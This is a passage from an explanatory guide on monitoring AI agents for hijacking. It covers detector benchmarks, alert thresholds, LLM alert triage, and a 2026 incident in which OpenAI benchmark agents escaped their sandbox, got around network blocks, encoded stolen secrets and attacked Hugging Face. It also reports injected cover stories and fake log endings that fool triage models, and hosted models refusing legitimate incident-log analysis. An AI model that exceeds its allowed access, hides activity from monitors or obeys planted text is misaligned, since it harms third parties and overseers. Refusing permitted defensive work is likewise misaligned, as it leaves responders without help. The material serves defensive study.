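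The same thing happens when the training and test data share tasks. When Zavrak split sessions at random instead, the AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.898 without tool-call text and from 0.891 to 0.992 with it. Different tasks use different tools, so the detector could recognise tasks that it had seen mostly with attacks. A buyer who saw only the random-split results would think that tool names and response lengths were nearly enough to detect attacks.

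Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on one benchmark, AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions, and tested them on another, AgentDojo. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing, even for a detector that reached 0.996 when they trained and tested it within AgentDojo. Each benchmark had superficial clues, such as templates or fixed attack phrases, that separated its attacks from its harmless sessions but were useless elsewhere.

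New tools caused a different problem. Some detectors ranked above others when they knew more than about half of the tools in the test sessions, but the order reversed when they knew fewer. The detectors had an input reserved for unknown tools but had never used it in training, so their response to it was arbitrary. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely removed the reversal. The support company can do this too, and before giving the agent a new tool, it should test a detector with a tool left out of training.

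In the same work, Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven published evaluations. In the test sets that mixed harmless sessions with attacks or other anomalies, the anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, far more than in real traffic. Six evaluations did not test on a second benchmark or data source. An adversary can also imitate normal behaviour, but only one of the eleven included attackers who adapted to the detector.

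### A monitor tested on live agents

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested monitors on 2,823 recorded episodes from live agents. The agents used three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey says in one place that 770 episodes used real tools and in another that all the episodes did, so it is unclear how realistic most of the data are.

The main monitor learns only from healthy runs. From the steps so far, it predicts the next step's text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and details such as the tool used, the delay and any error. It keeps a separate running total (CUSUM) of its prediction errors for each of these three kinds of telemetry, and raises an alarm when any total passes a limit set using other healthy runs. Scoring a step takes about 0.2 milliseconds, so the monitor could run on every step with very little overhead.

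Most of the failures were faults that Dubey introduced deliberately, rather than attacks. Agents repeated themselves, hit a series of tool errors, drifted from their goal or received corrupted results. The experiment is therefore more informative about agents that go wrong by themselves than about hijacked agents.

On the same research task, with the limit set for the same rate of false alarms, the monitor caught 57% of failures in a Qwen model but only 38% in Gemini. Gemini's episodes typically ended four steps after the fault, while Qwen's ran for eight. When Dubey compared episodes with similar numbers of steps remaining, the rates were 53% for Gemini and 56% for Qwen. The monitor needs several steps to gather evidence, so it may be too slow to stop a hijacked support agent that can do harm with a single lookup.

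Several results that looked good in simulation or under assumptions got much worse when Dubey measured them on real telemetry.

| Measure | Simulated or assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught with about 5% false alarms | 71% | 5% on another group's benchmark |
| Failures caught by a language-model judge | 90% | 55% |
| False alarms from the judge | 2% | 5% |
| Share of the judge's detections kept when the monitor decides when to call it | 82% | 43% |

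In the first row, the monitor still ranked failures above healthy runs reasonably well on the other group's benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.745. But the alarm limit was wrong for the new agents, and most failures ended within three steps. ATBench contains unsafe sessions rather than ordinary failures, and the monitor caught 31% of these sessions. It caught about half of those in which an agent took actions beyond its privileges but only 4% of those involving inaccurate information.

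The judge and the monitor missed different failures. The judge caught every case of goal drift but only 18% of corrupted results, whereas the monitor caught all the corrupted results in the same data. Using both may therefore catch more failures than using either alone.

The monitor did badly on failures that arose without a planted fault. With the model on a more random setting, 11 of 30 runs failed. Seven of these stopped without an answer, and three invented a figure. The monitor caught only one of the three invented figures. It ranked the failures no higher than the healthy runs, and it gave false alarms on 36% of healthy runs even after Dubey adjusted it for the new setting. A very short check for an empty or unfinished answer caught all seven runs that had stopped.

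Other simple checks beat the monitor. One recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool results, and another checked whether the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and gave 11 false alarms. Because Dubey had written the checks after studying those failures, he tested them unchanged on 120 new runs. They caught 93% of failures, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs.

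These checks work because the program has access to the correct answer. Limiting each session to the record of the customer who is asking works the same way and needs no baseline. The baseline is more useful when the company can't say in advance what the correct action is.

### Why agents are harder to baseline than staff

An employee usually works at regular hours, from one or two places, on a small number of records, so a login at 3 a.m. from another country can be a sign of misuse. The support agent works at all hours, and if each of its million daily sessions lasts a minute, about 700 are running at any moment. The time of day and the number of simultaneous sessions are therefore little help in judging whether an individual session is normal.

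Agents also change more abruptly than employees, whose jobs may stay much the same for years. A company can replace an agent's model or rewrite its instructions in an afternoon. If a new model reads each record twice to check its work, the rarest transition in the table would become routine, and the old baseline might flag most of the day's sessions. Dubey found a similar effect when he set up the monitor on a Qwen model and applied it to a Llama model doing the same work. Its AUROC was 0.527, and it gave false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After he refitted it on the Llama model's own runs, its AUROC was 0.885.

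Refitting takes little computing, since Dubey's monitor needs only 1.7 seconds. Collecting enough clean traces from the new version takes longer. Before release, a company can run the new version on recorded requests, which it can't do with staff. It can then send the new version 1% of real sessions, which at the support company would provide 10,000 traces in a day. If the new version behaves very differently from the old one, someone should find out why before accepting its behaviour as normal.

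New tasks are harder to prepare for. According to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026), an agent may choose steps that nobody specified and use a system that the person who assigned the task never uses. To judge such a step, an analyst may need to know the assignment and whose permissions the agent used. A general-purpose assistant might receive a new kind of assignment every hour, so there is no earlier behaviour to compare many of its actions with.

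Some agents exist too briefly to have a history. A software company's security chief gave the example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team might see the network traffic without knowing which agent produced it. For an agent like this, the team can only compare its behaviour with a baseline for its role or task.

Staff can also be hard to baseline. The same article describes an authorised healthcare user who logs in several times in three months and then not again for up to a year. A monitor that flags long absences would raise a false alarm at each return. A support agent with a few fixed tasks may be easier to baseline than this user, so the difficulty depends on how varied the agent's work is.

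### What vendors report

In November 2026, the security company Abnormal AI published a survey of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Forty-six per cent said they were not at all effective at establishing what is normal for AI agents. About two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective, according to Help Net Security. IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior* also reports that 43.6% had difficulty defining a baseline for agents.

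Respondents sounded more confident elsewhere in the survey, where 87% said their organisations had mostly or fully put behavioural baselining into operation, according to IT Brew. But Help Net Security reports that 76% maintained baselines for user logins, while only about half did so for AI agents. The 87% figure probably refers mainly to people and conventional systems. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that she thinks current tools focus more on human behaviour.

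Abnormal AI sells behavioural monitoring, so it benefits if companies worry about their baselines. The survey also asked people to rate their own organisations and did not test whether those who felt effective could find an attack. The survey is reasonable evidence that professionals disagree about how well agent baselines work, but not of who is right.

Other surveys suggest that many companies lack the traces needed for a baseline. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports a survey of 1,100 decision-makers in which 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could audit every action an agent takes. In a survey of more than 380 professionals by the vendor Salt Security, covered in ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, only 12.5% could consistently trace an agent's whole path from instruction to outcome.

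Vendors are already selling baselines of agent behaviour. Abnormal AI has put a cloud product into private preview that learns the normal behaviour of people, machines and agents. BetaNews' *Over 75 percent of cybersecurity professionals worry about AI agent risks* reports that Darktrace launched a product to monitor how AI agents behave and what they access. Darktrace announced it alongside its own survey. Exabeam's *AI Is Helping Security Teams* also uses a survey, of 134 visitors to the company's trade fair booth, to promote analytics for human and AI identities.

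Abnormal AI promotes baselines as a way to flag an agent that tries to access a system it has never used. But the company also says agents are useful because they find unplanned ways to do a task, and a baseline that flags every new approach will produce many false alarms on the most capable agents.

None of these surveys and announcements independently tests a product. Abbasi and colleagues did independently test AlignmentCheck, which anyone can download, but they used different judge models from Meta's default and left out the filter that normally runs beside it, so even that test doesn't measure the complete system. A company considering a commercial product could ask to run it on a month of its own agent's traces, including a week in which the agent's model changed. It could also plant attacks that the vendor hasn't seen.

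## Choosing thresholds and handling alerts

A detector usually gives each session a score, and the support company has to decide what score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more hijacked sessions but also gives the analysts more harmless ones to read. Because hijackings are so rare, even a detector that does well in tests can raise far more false alarms than real ones.

### The base-rate problem

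Suppose the detector catches 95% of hijacked sessions and has a false-positive rate of 1%. On a day with 1,000,000 sessions, 10 of them hijacked, it raises an average of 9.5 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 1,000 is real.

Bayes' rule gives the precision for any set of rates. If *H* means that a session is hijacked and *A* means that it raises an alert, then

P(*H* | *A*) = P(*H*) P(*A* | *H*) / [P(*H*) P(*A* | *H*) + P(not *H*) P(*A* | not *H*)]

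For the support company, this is

(0.00001 × 0.95) / (0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.99999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00095

or about 0.1%. Harmless sessions contribute about 1,000 times as much to the denominator as hijacked ones, so better recall hardly changes the result. Even perfect recall would add only half a true alert a day. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate has to fall to 9.5 in 999,990, or about 0.00095%.

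In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied this reasoning to a small computer network. He assumed a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even with perfect recall, the false-positive rate had to be about 0.001% for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% would be real. Based on research on power station and factory operators, Axelsson thought most people would stop trusting an alarm that was false half the time. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so 50% is only a rough guide.

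Published "false-positive rates" often give the share of alerts that are false, rather than the share of harmless events that trigger alerts. *CORTEX* (2025), which describes a triage system, cites such rates of near 99% from studies and 40–45% from industry reports. By the same measure, the support company's detector would have a rate of 99.9%.

A buyer should also ask whether the vendor counted false positives per step or per session. If a detector has a 1% false-positive rate per step and its errors are independent, it raises at least one false alert in about 33% of harmless 40-step sessions (1 − 0.99⁴⁰).

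### What a second detector adds

Suppose the company adds another detector with the same rates and raises an alert only when both flag a session. If the detectors' errors are independent, the company gets 0.95² × 10 ≈ 9 true alerts and 0.01² × 999,990 ≈ 100 false ones a day. It loses about half a true alert a day but avoids 99% of the false ones, so precision rises from 0.1% to about 8%.

Detectors' errors often aren't independent. Two baselines built from the same traces may both flag a customer who handles orders for a large family. If the second detector flags 20% of the harmless sessions that the first one flags, rather than 1%, the company gets 2,000 false alerts instead of 100.

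The company can check this without labelled attacks, because nearly all its sessions are harmless. If each detector flags 10,000 sessions a day, about 100 should overlap by chance. An overlap of 2,000 would mean the errors are strongly related. The company can then repeat the count within each type of question. If the excess overlap disappears, separate thresholds for each type may solve the problem.

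Detectors can also miss the same attacks, and the company needs to plant attacks to find out whether they do. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave 225 attack alerts to five triage methods that used the same language model. All five missed the same 26 attacks and caught the same 32. Given each method's miss rate, all five would have missed about 9 and caught about 4 if their errors had been independent. Detectors that use different telemetry, such as the agent's trace and the database log, are more likely to make different mistakes.

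Requiring exactly two detectors to agree also wastes information, because some signals are much stronger than others. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a more flexible method in a simulated cloud company with 35 log sources and 26 types of attack. Each person, device or service has a risk *r* between 0 and 1. A signal of weight *w* raises it to

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*), with *w* = *s*/(1 + *f*/10)

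where *s* is the signal's score and *f* is how many times a day its rule fires. The risk halves every six hours. An alert requires a risk of 0.7 and either two signals or one with a weight of at least 0.5.

For example, a score of 0.9 from a rule that fires five times a day has a weight of 0.6. A second signal with the same score, from a rule that fires 20 times a day, has a weight of 0.3. Together they give a risk of 0.72, which is enough for an alert. If the second rule fired 290 times a day, its weight would be 0.03 and the risk only 0.61. This method produced 30 false alerts a day, compared with 290 for a similar method that had the same recall but discounted frequent rules much less.

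When a signal concerned a person or device, Canale also raised the risk of anything linked to that person or device. With a limit of ten false alerts a day, this increased recall from 62% to 81% for attacks that left evidence in several layers, but only from 63% to 66% for attacks in a single layer. The support company could link ticket 88417 to its author and to the session that read it. It should not spread risk through the agent, because every session is linked to the agent. Canale blocks such spread through anything with more than 150 links.

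These are best-case results, because the simulation recorded every layer and every identity. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which came from a single source, Canale's methods found the authorised attackers' activity only once within the limit.

### Setting the threshold from costs and hours

If an analyst needs 15 minutes for each alert, 100 alerts take 25 hours, or a working day for about three people. The 10,000 false alerts from a single detector would take 2,500 hours.

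Suppose a review costs $20, a missed hijacking costs $5,000, and an analyst recognises every hijacking she reviews. The company tests four thresholds and gets the following results for an average day (the figures are invented).

| Threshold | Hijackings caught | False alerts | Review hours | Cost of reviews and misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 6 | 20 | 6.5 | $20,520 |
| High | 8 | 60 | 17 | $11,360 |
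| Medium | 9 | 100 | 27 | $7,180 |
| Low | 9.5 | 10,000 | 2,502 | $202,690 |

Reviewing an alert is worthwhile if the probability that it is real exceeds the cost of the review divided by the cost of a miss, which here is 20/5,000, or 0.4%. The company should apply this test to the extra alerts that a lower threshold adds, not to the average across all alerts. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one adds 41 alerts, of which one (2.4%) is real, so it passes. Moving from medium to low adds about 9,900 alerts, of which an average of 0.5 (0.005%) are real hijackings, so it fails.

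If the analysts have only 20 hours a day for review, the company has to use the high threshold for now. The table shows that about ten more hours a day would save over $4,000 a day, which is a good argument for hiring someone.

Analysts make mistakes too. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for investigating security incidents, estimates that experienced analysts recognise about 85–90% of real attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. If an analyst recognises 87% of hijackings, the break-even probability rises from 0.4% to 0.46%.

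Developers should do this calculation separately for each kind of attack. If the theft of model weights would cost a developer $100 million, a $20 review is worthwhile even when only one alert in five million is real. Alerts about weight theft should have their own queue, so that they never wait behind alerts about suspicious refund questions.

A company also needs to check its threshold regularly after setting it. Canale chose thresholds for ten false alerts a day on some simulated runs and applied them to seven new ones. The average stayed near ten, but each of the better methods exceeded the limit in two to four runs. When the simulated company grew tenfold, one method's recall within the same limit fell from 62% to 32%, because more harmless activity took up the analysts' attention.

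Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that false positives deserve as much analysis as true positives. At the support company, analysts could record the cause of each false alert. If a new returns procedure caused a third of them, refitting the baseline for returns would save more time than raising the threshold for all activity.

### When to block, pause or only record

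Instead of reviewing an alert, the company might block the suspicious record lookup and make the customer start a new session. Suppose this costs about $2 if the customer is innocent. By the same calculation, blocking is worthwhile above a probability of about 0.04%, a tenth of the threshold for a review.

Even the single detector with 10,000 false alerts a day passes this test. Blocking all those lookups would cost about $20,000 a day and prevent up to $47,500 of harm. But it would annoy 1% of customers every day, which may cost more than $2 each in the long run. An attacker could also learn from the blocks which wording to avoid, or plant text that makes the company block other people. Automatic blocking is therefore safest when the company can state exactly what is forbidden, such as opening a record that doesn't belong to the customer in the session.

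Pausing stops the agent until a person approves the action. It suits actions that are hard to reverse and can wait, such as issuing a large refund or deleting a record. It works badly in a live chat if approval takes an hour, so the company shouldn't require approval for every unusual lookup.

Weak signals, such as tools used in an unusual order, are usually only worth recording, though they can still add to a session's risk. A provider that has found part of a group of abusive accounts may also keep recording for a while to find the rest. The abuse continues in the meantime, so the provider should set an end date for this period.

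In Canale's simulation, acting automatically on a language model's verdicts contained 17 attacks at a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 32 at a median of 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert. Automation cut human reviews from 76 to 6 a day, but 2 of its 16 daily actions affected harmless activity.

A response to an alert should disrupt as little of the system as possible. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* describes a product from the vendor JetStream that isolates and restarts one agent without stopping the whole system. Before restarting an agent, the company should save the agent's trace and memory, because they may be the only evidence of what happened. It should also check the memory for planted instructions, which would otherwise survive the restart.

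### Why anomaly detection rarely left the laboratory

Researchers had published a great deal about finding attacks with machine learning by 2010, but few companies used these methods. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) asked why the same methods had succeeded in other fields, such as product recommendations and spam filtering.

Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at finding more examples of something familiar than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector gets only examples of normal activity and has to treat everything else as suspect. Nobody can collect an example of every normal activity.

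Mistakes have more serious consequences in threat detection than in product recommendation. A shopper can ignore a bad book recommendation, but an analyst has to investigate a false alarm, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Network traffic varies so much from hour to hour that unusual but harmless activity is common.

Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between a detector's output and what an operator needs to know. A detector can flag a session as unusual, but the operator has to find out whether it is an attack or a new way of doing permitted work. Finally, researchers had few realistic public datasets for testing, and attackers could change their behaviour to avoid a detector.

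Language models mainly help with the semantic gap. A model can look up the customer's request, check whether the company has just changed a procedure and explain in a paragraph why a session looks harmful. It can also dismiss many false alarms, which makes them less of a burden. But it can only triage attacks that a detector has already flagged. Canale's full system detected 88% of the attacks whose types its rules covered and 17% of attacks of other types, so new types of attack are still hard to detect. If the model reads text written by an attacker, the attacker can also try to manipulate the model.

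### How well language models triage alerts

In language-model triage, a program sends the model an alert with related records and context, such as who owns a device. The model may also search the logs itself. It then recommends closing the alert or passing it to an analyst, usually with a reason and a confidence level. In Canale's tests a model call cost less than one cent, so the company could afford to send the model all 10,000 alerts.

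*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly, including all 50 false alarms. On a second set of 35 alerts, it found four of the five attacks. These samples are too small for the support company's purposes. A model that wrongly passes on 5% of false alarms would still have an 8% chance of getting 50 in a row right. At 10,000 false alarms a day, it would wrongly pass on 500.

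Tsegai and colleagues set a harder task, in which the model had to search for the evidence itself. They replayed four days of records from a company network and gave OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 a sample of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. They tried five ways of organising the investigation, including repeated searches, a vote among several investigations and having the model review its own answer. The simplest method, a single pass with up to three searches, performed best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

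The models often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. With one method, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. An empty result may only mean that the model searched the wrong hour or machine. Self-review also made the decisions less accurate. With one method it corrected 16 errors and introduced 79, and with another it corrected 25 and introduced 132.

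Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third judges between them. The judge can close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the search was thorough enough. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, and its reported scores imply about 12 false alarms among 1,022 harmless alerts. At the same rate, about 120 of the support company's 10,000 false alerts would remain, nearly as few as with a second independent detector.

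However, the sample was unusually easy in one respect. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and raised no alerts on harmless activity in the sample. A one-line filter on the rule number would have caught those 220 with no false alarms, slightly outperforming AIDA. The results are good evidence of how models go wrong in an investigation, but weak evidence that AIDA could tell attack alerts from harmless ones that look similar.

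In Canale's simulation, language models removed about 90% of the false alerts but also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the detectors had found. Restricting which alerts the model could close helped a great deal. In the final design, alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9. With Google's Gemini 4, this design cut false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

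The detectors in that design found 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached the analysts regardless of the model's answer. The other 25 depended on the model, which lost none of them in the first three simulated runs but lost four attacks in three later runs. The support company could similarly let a model close an alert about an odd sequence of tools, but not one about a stolen database token.

A company that trains its own triage model also sets a threshold through the rewards it chooses. Canale's training gave the model +1 for closing a false alert, −1 for closing a real one, +0.5 for sending a real one to review and 0 for sending a false one. If *p* is the probability that the alert is real, closing earns 1 − 2*p* on average and review earns 0.5*p*, so closing earns the model more whenever *p* is below 0.4. The support company's review threshold was 0.4%, which is 100 times lower. Matching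 that threshold would require a penalty of about 250, instead of 1, for closing a real alert. After this training, the model closed more real alerts of unfamiliar types in all six runs, and raising the penalty fivefold gave mixed results.

Ryan Greenblatt said an AI analysis of the July attack on Hugging Face was "often missing key details", wrong or overconfident, according to Fortune (2026).

### Text that misleads the triage model

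Attackers write some of the text that the triage model reads. A ticket, a web address or the username from a failed login can contain a message to the model, and the logs will store it automatically.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, using synthetic logs. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label an attack as harmless. False claims of authority, such as a note that appeared to come from a security administrator, made it label 68% of attacks as harmless. That figure fell to 15% when the prompt marked each field and warned that its contents were untrusted.

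Summaries were easier to manipulate. Text that imitated the end of the log and a final verdict succeeded in 96% of cases without a defence and in 38% when the program restricted the model to fixed forms of answer. The model left the attack out or played it down, and rarely called it harmless outright. An analyst who read only the summary would have had no reason to look further. Across all attacks and tasks, the average success rate was 26.6% with no defence and 11.8% with the strongest one.

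Plausible excuses can still lead newer models to close alerts. Canale had an attacker model write text for fields that an intruder controls and try again after seeing each verdict. The successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that the operations team had approved a debugging tool for an urgent repair. Among alerts that a small Gemini model had not already closed, the attacker got 56% closed within eight attempts. With Gemini 4, it got 17% closed within four attempts, or 8% when a program restricted what the model could close.

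The support company should therefore check such claims against a source the attacker can't edit. If someone writes in a ticket that a manager approved the lookup of record 9003, the program should look for the approval in the company's approval system. For severe alerts, Pandey and Bhujang recommend treating the model's output as advice.

### Escalation

When triage confirms that an alert is serious, somebody has to be able to stop the attack quickly. The company should decide in advance who that is, what they may stop and what happens if they don't answer. The support company might use these levels.

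| Level | Example | Time limit | Who may act | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Unusual order of tools | One week | An analyst may change a rule | The alert stays on record |
| Medium | Two detectors flag a session | Four hours | An analyst may end the session and quarantine a ticket | The engineer on call gets the alert |
| High | Database token used on the wrong machine | 15 minutes | The engineer on call may revoke the token | The system revokes it |
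| Critical | Many agents open unrelated records | Five minutes | Anyone on call may stop every agent with database access | The system stops them |

The time limits for responding to alerts should depend on how fast an attack does harm. A thief who copies ten customer records a second gets 9,000 in 15 minutes but 144,000 in four hours. No person can respond fast enough to protect the first customer's record in a one-minute session, so the company needs an automatic block for such sessions.

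The person on call must be able to act without first finding a manager, and should not be punished for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary. The default response also matters when people can't tell what an alert means. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a severe alert.

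After stopping the agent, the company also has to find out what it changed. In a survey by the monitoring vendor WanAware, nine in ten IT leaders said they could find rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the effects within minutes, according to IT Brew. The written procedure should include searching every log for the session's trace identifier and credential.

### Testing the whole chain

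A company can test detection, triage and response together by staging harmless attacks. The support company might file a ticket that tries to make the agent open a fake customer's record. Engineers then check whether the logs recorded the lookup, the detector raised an alert, the triage model passed it on, the analyst recognised the attack and somebody contained it in time.

Suppose the company stages 200 such attacks over several months.

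| Stage | Attacks remaining | Share kept from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Logs record it | 196 | 98% |
| Detector raises an alert | 176 | 90% |
| Triage model passes it on | 150 | 85% |
| Analyst confirms it | 135 | 90% |
| Responder contains it in time | 120 | 89% |

Each stage looks fairly good by itself, but together they contain only 60% of the attacks. The triage model misses the most, so the company should examine it first. Checking a random sample of closed alerts can't replace these tests, because missed attacks are usually too rare to show up in the sample.

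The analysts shouldn't know which alerts are tests, but a supervisor needs a list of them so that she can stop a test before it disrupts real work.

Canale suggests running staged attacks every night to check whether a change has broken something. The attacks should vary, because repeating the same ticket mostly tests whether yesterday's detector still works, and some should come from people who didn't write the rules. A good run can still be misleading, since a detector that misses 10% of attacks has a 4% chance of passing 30 tests in a row.

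### What to report

A monthly report should give recall for each attack technique, along with the number of staged attacks used to measure it. If a company tests ten techniques equally often and detects every attack except those using the tenth, its average recall is 90%. An attacker who discovers the gap can use the tenth technique every time.

Precision should be calculated from alerts that analysts have investigated, excluding staged attacks. If the company counts 100 alerts from staged attacks in a month with 300 real alerts and 2,700 false ones, the apparent precision rises from 10% to about 13%, although the detector hasn't changed. The report should also give the number of alerts per day and the hours analysts spend on them, because a team can raise precision by ignoring weaker alerts.

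Time to detect runs from the attacker's first harmful action to the first alert. Time to contain runs from that alert until the attacker can do no more harm. The company should report the median and the slowest cases for both.

Missed attacks have no detection time, so the median detection time can make a programme look better than it is. If a company detects 12 of 20 staged attacks in a median of four minutes and never notices the other eight, reporting "four minutes" leaves out 40% of the attacks. The share of all staged attacks contained within an hour is harder to misread.

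## How detection worked and failed in the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without either company planning it, so the incident tested detection outside the controlled conditions of a staged attack. Both companies have since published much of what they found in their logs. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to find and exploit flaws in software. Their test environment was supposed to have no internet access, but OpenAI's staff had seen agents getting around such limits weeks earlier.

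### What OpenAI noticed, and when

Most of the early signs involved a package server, an internal machine from which agents could download software.

| Date | Signal | Who noticed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet against the rules | An internal team | None reported |
| 27 June | Port sweep inside the research environment | A monitoring tool, then on-call staff | Let the run continue |
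| 4–5 July | The package server fails, and an unauthorised account turns up on it | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | Rebuild the server and resume testing |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet and attack Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as it reports | None |
| 19 July | Unusual use of identities linked to the package server | A monitoring tool | Stop the ExploitGym runs |
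| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | Responders | Contact Hugging Face and block the evaluation |

The earliest message between agents on the server that OpenAI has reported dates from 12 May, so the internal team noticed the exchange within about two weeks. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did about it.

A port sweep tries the same port on many machines to see which respond. After the alert on 27 June, responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run. They also found that agents were exchanging messages through the package server and using it to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not have to stop.

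OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. One plausible explanation is that agents in a hacking test are expected to behave like hackers, so a port sweep looks like part of the work. The technique alone couldn't show whether the agents were misbehaving. A better check would have been whether they were attacking their assigned targets.

A simple rule that flagged every new administrator account might have produced a clearer alert a day earlier. Agents created two such accounts on the package server at 20:28 and 20:37 UTC on 26 June. Engineers rarely need to create administrator accounts there, so the rule would probably have raised few false alarms. Responders found an unauthorised account about nine days later, on 5 July, and only because heavy agent activity had made the server fail.

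They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. The rebuilt server went live early on 6 July, and testing resumed the next day. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuild.

Warning signs appeared in that period too. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. On 9 July, the network controls blocked another agent, which then found a way around them. Arora recommended watching for agents that are denied and then try another way, but OpenAI mentions no alert from either event.

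The next reported alert came at 12:03 on 19 July. The agents kept working while responders investigated, and by 14:43 the agents had begun reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. If the alert had automatically suspended the identities involved, the agents might not have reached those secrets.

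On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company to have them revoked. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and had seen OpenAI's server name and the agents' outside storage account in its own investigation. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

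The port-sweep alert had come 23 days earlier. OpenAI had also spoken to Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach affected its data. If the companies had compared server and account names then, they might have made the connection three days sooner.

### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face learned of the attack from its own monitoring. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the breach before OpenAI made contact.

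Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) explains that a language model triages the company's security telemetry. The company found the intrusion by correlating several signals, as no single alert had exposed it.

Hugging Face seems to have correlated the signals late. It published a fuller timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of monitoring, including the SIEM, produced signals during the attack, but the company's systems neither connected them in time nor raised their severity as they should have. The two accounts are compatible if the signals were connected only after the agents had spread.

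The agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut network access. Detection therefore took less than 58 hours from the first extraction. Neither the July disclosure nor noze's summary gives the time of the first alert or the first human response, so they don't show how much of the delay came from paging.

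Hugging Face says it has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes "any day of the week". This suggests that the weekend slowed the response, though Hugging Face doesn't say so directly in its disclosure. A delay of a few hours mattered because the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

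Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, 44% of which took place on 11 July. It could not have seen all of them at the time. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, written by a threat-intelligence vendor, explains that the reconstruction also used logs recovered from an outside machine that the agents had taken over. Many of the 3,779 actions on 9 July took place before the agents got into Hugging Face.

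Some of the evidence in the logs was unreadable because the agents encoded much of what they sent. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that analysts recovered after reproducing the encoding. A detector that looks for passwords in outgoing text would have missed the encoded secrets too. The agents also sent commands and data through ordinary public websites, so a list of known malicious addresses would not have helped. A list of approved destinations would have caught some of this traffic, but the agents also used public datasets on Hugging Face's own site.

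According to noze, Hugging Face used network flow records after the attack to rule out bulk copying from one of its internal databases, which the agents had been able to read.

### Hosted models that refused to help

To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face first sent its logs to leading models through commercial services. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. According to noze, the models included Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

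Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The company says this let it finish the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. The stolen credentials in the logs also stayed inside the company.

The refusals came after Hugging Face had found the intrusion, so they didn't delay the first alert. They could have delayed the next step, finding out which credentials to revoke. Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost. It recommends choosing and vetting a model for this work before an incident. A company could test its choice during a drill by giving the model logs containing real exploit code from a staged attack.

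### The size of the operation

The best evidence of scale comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work.

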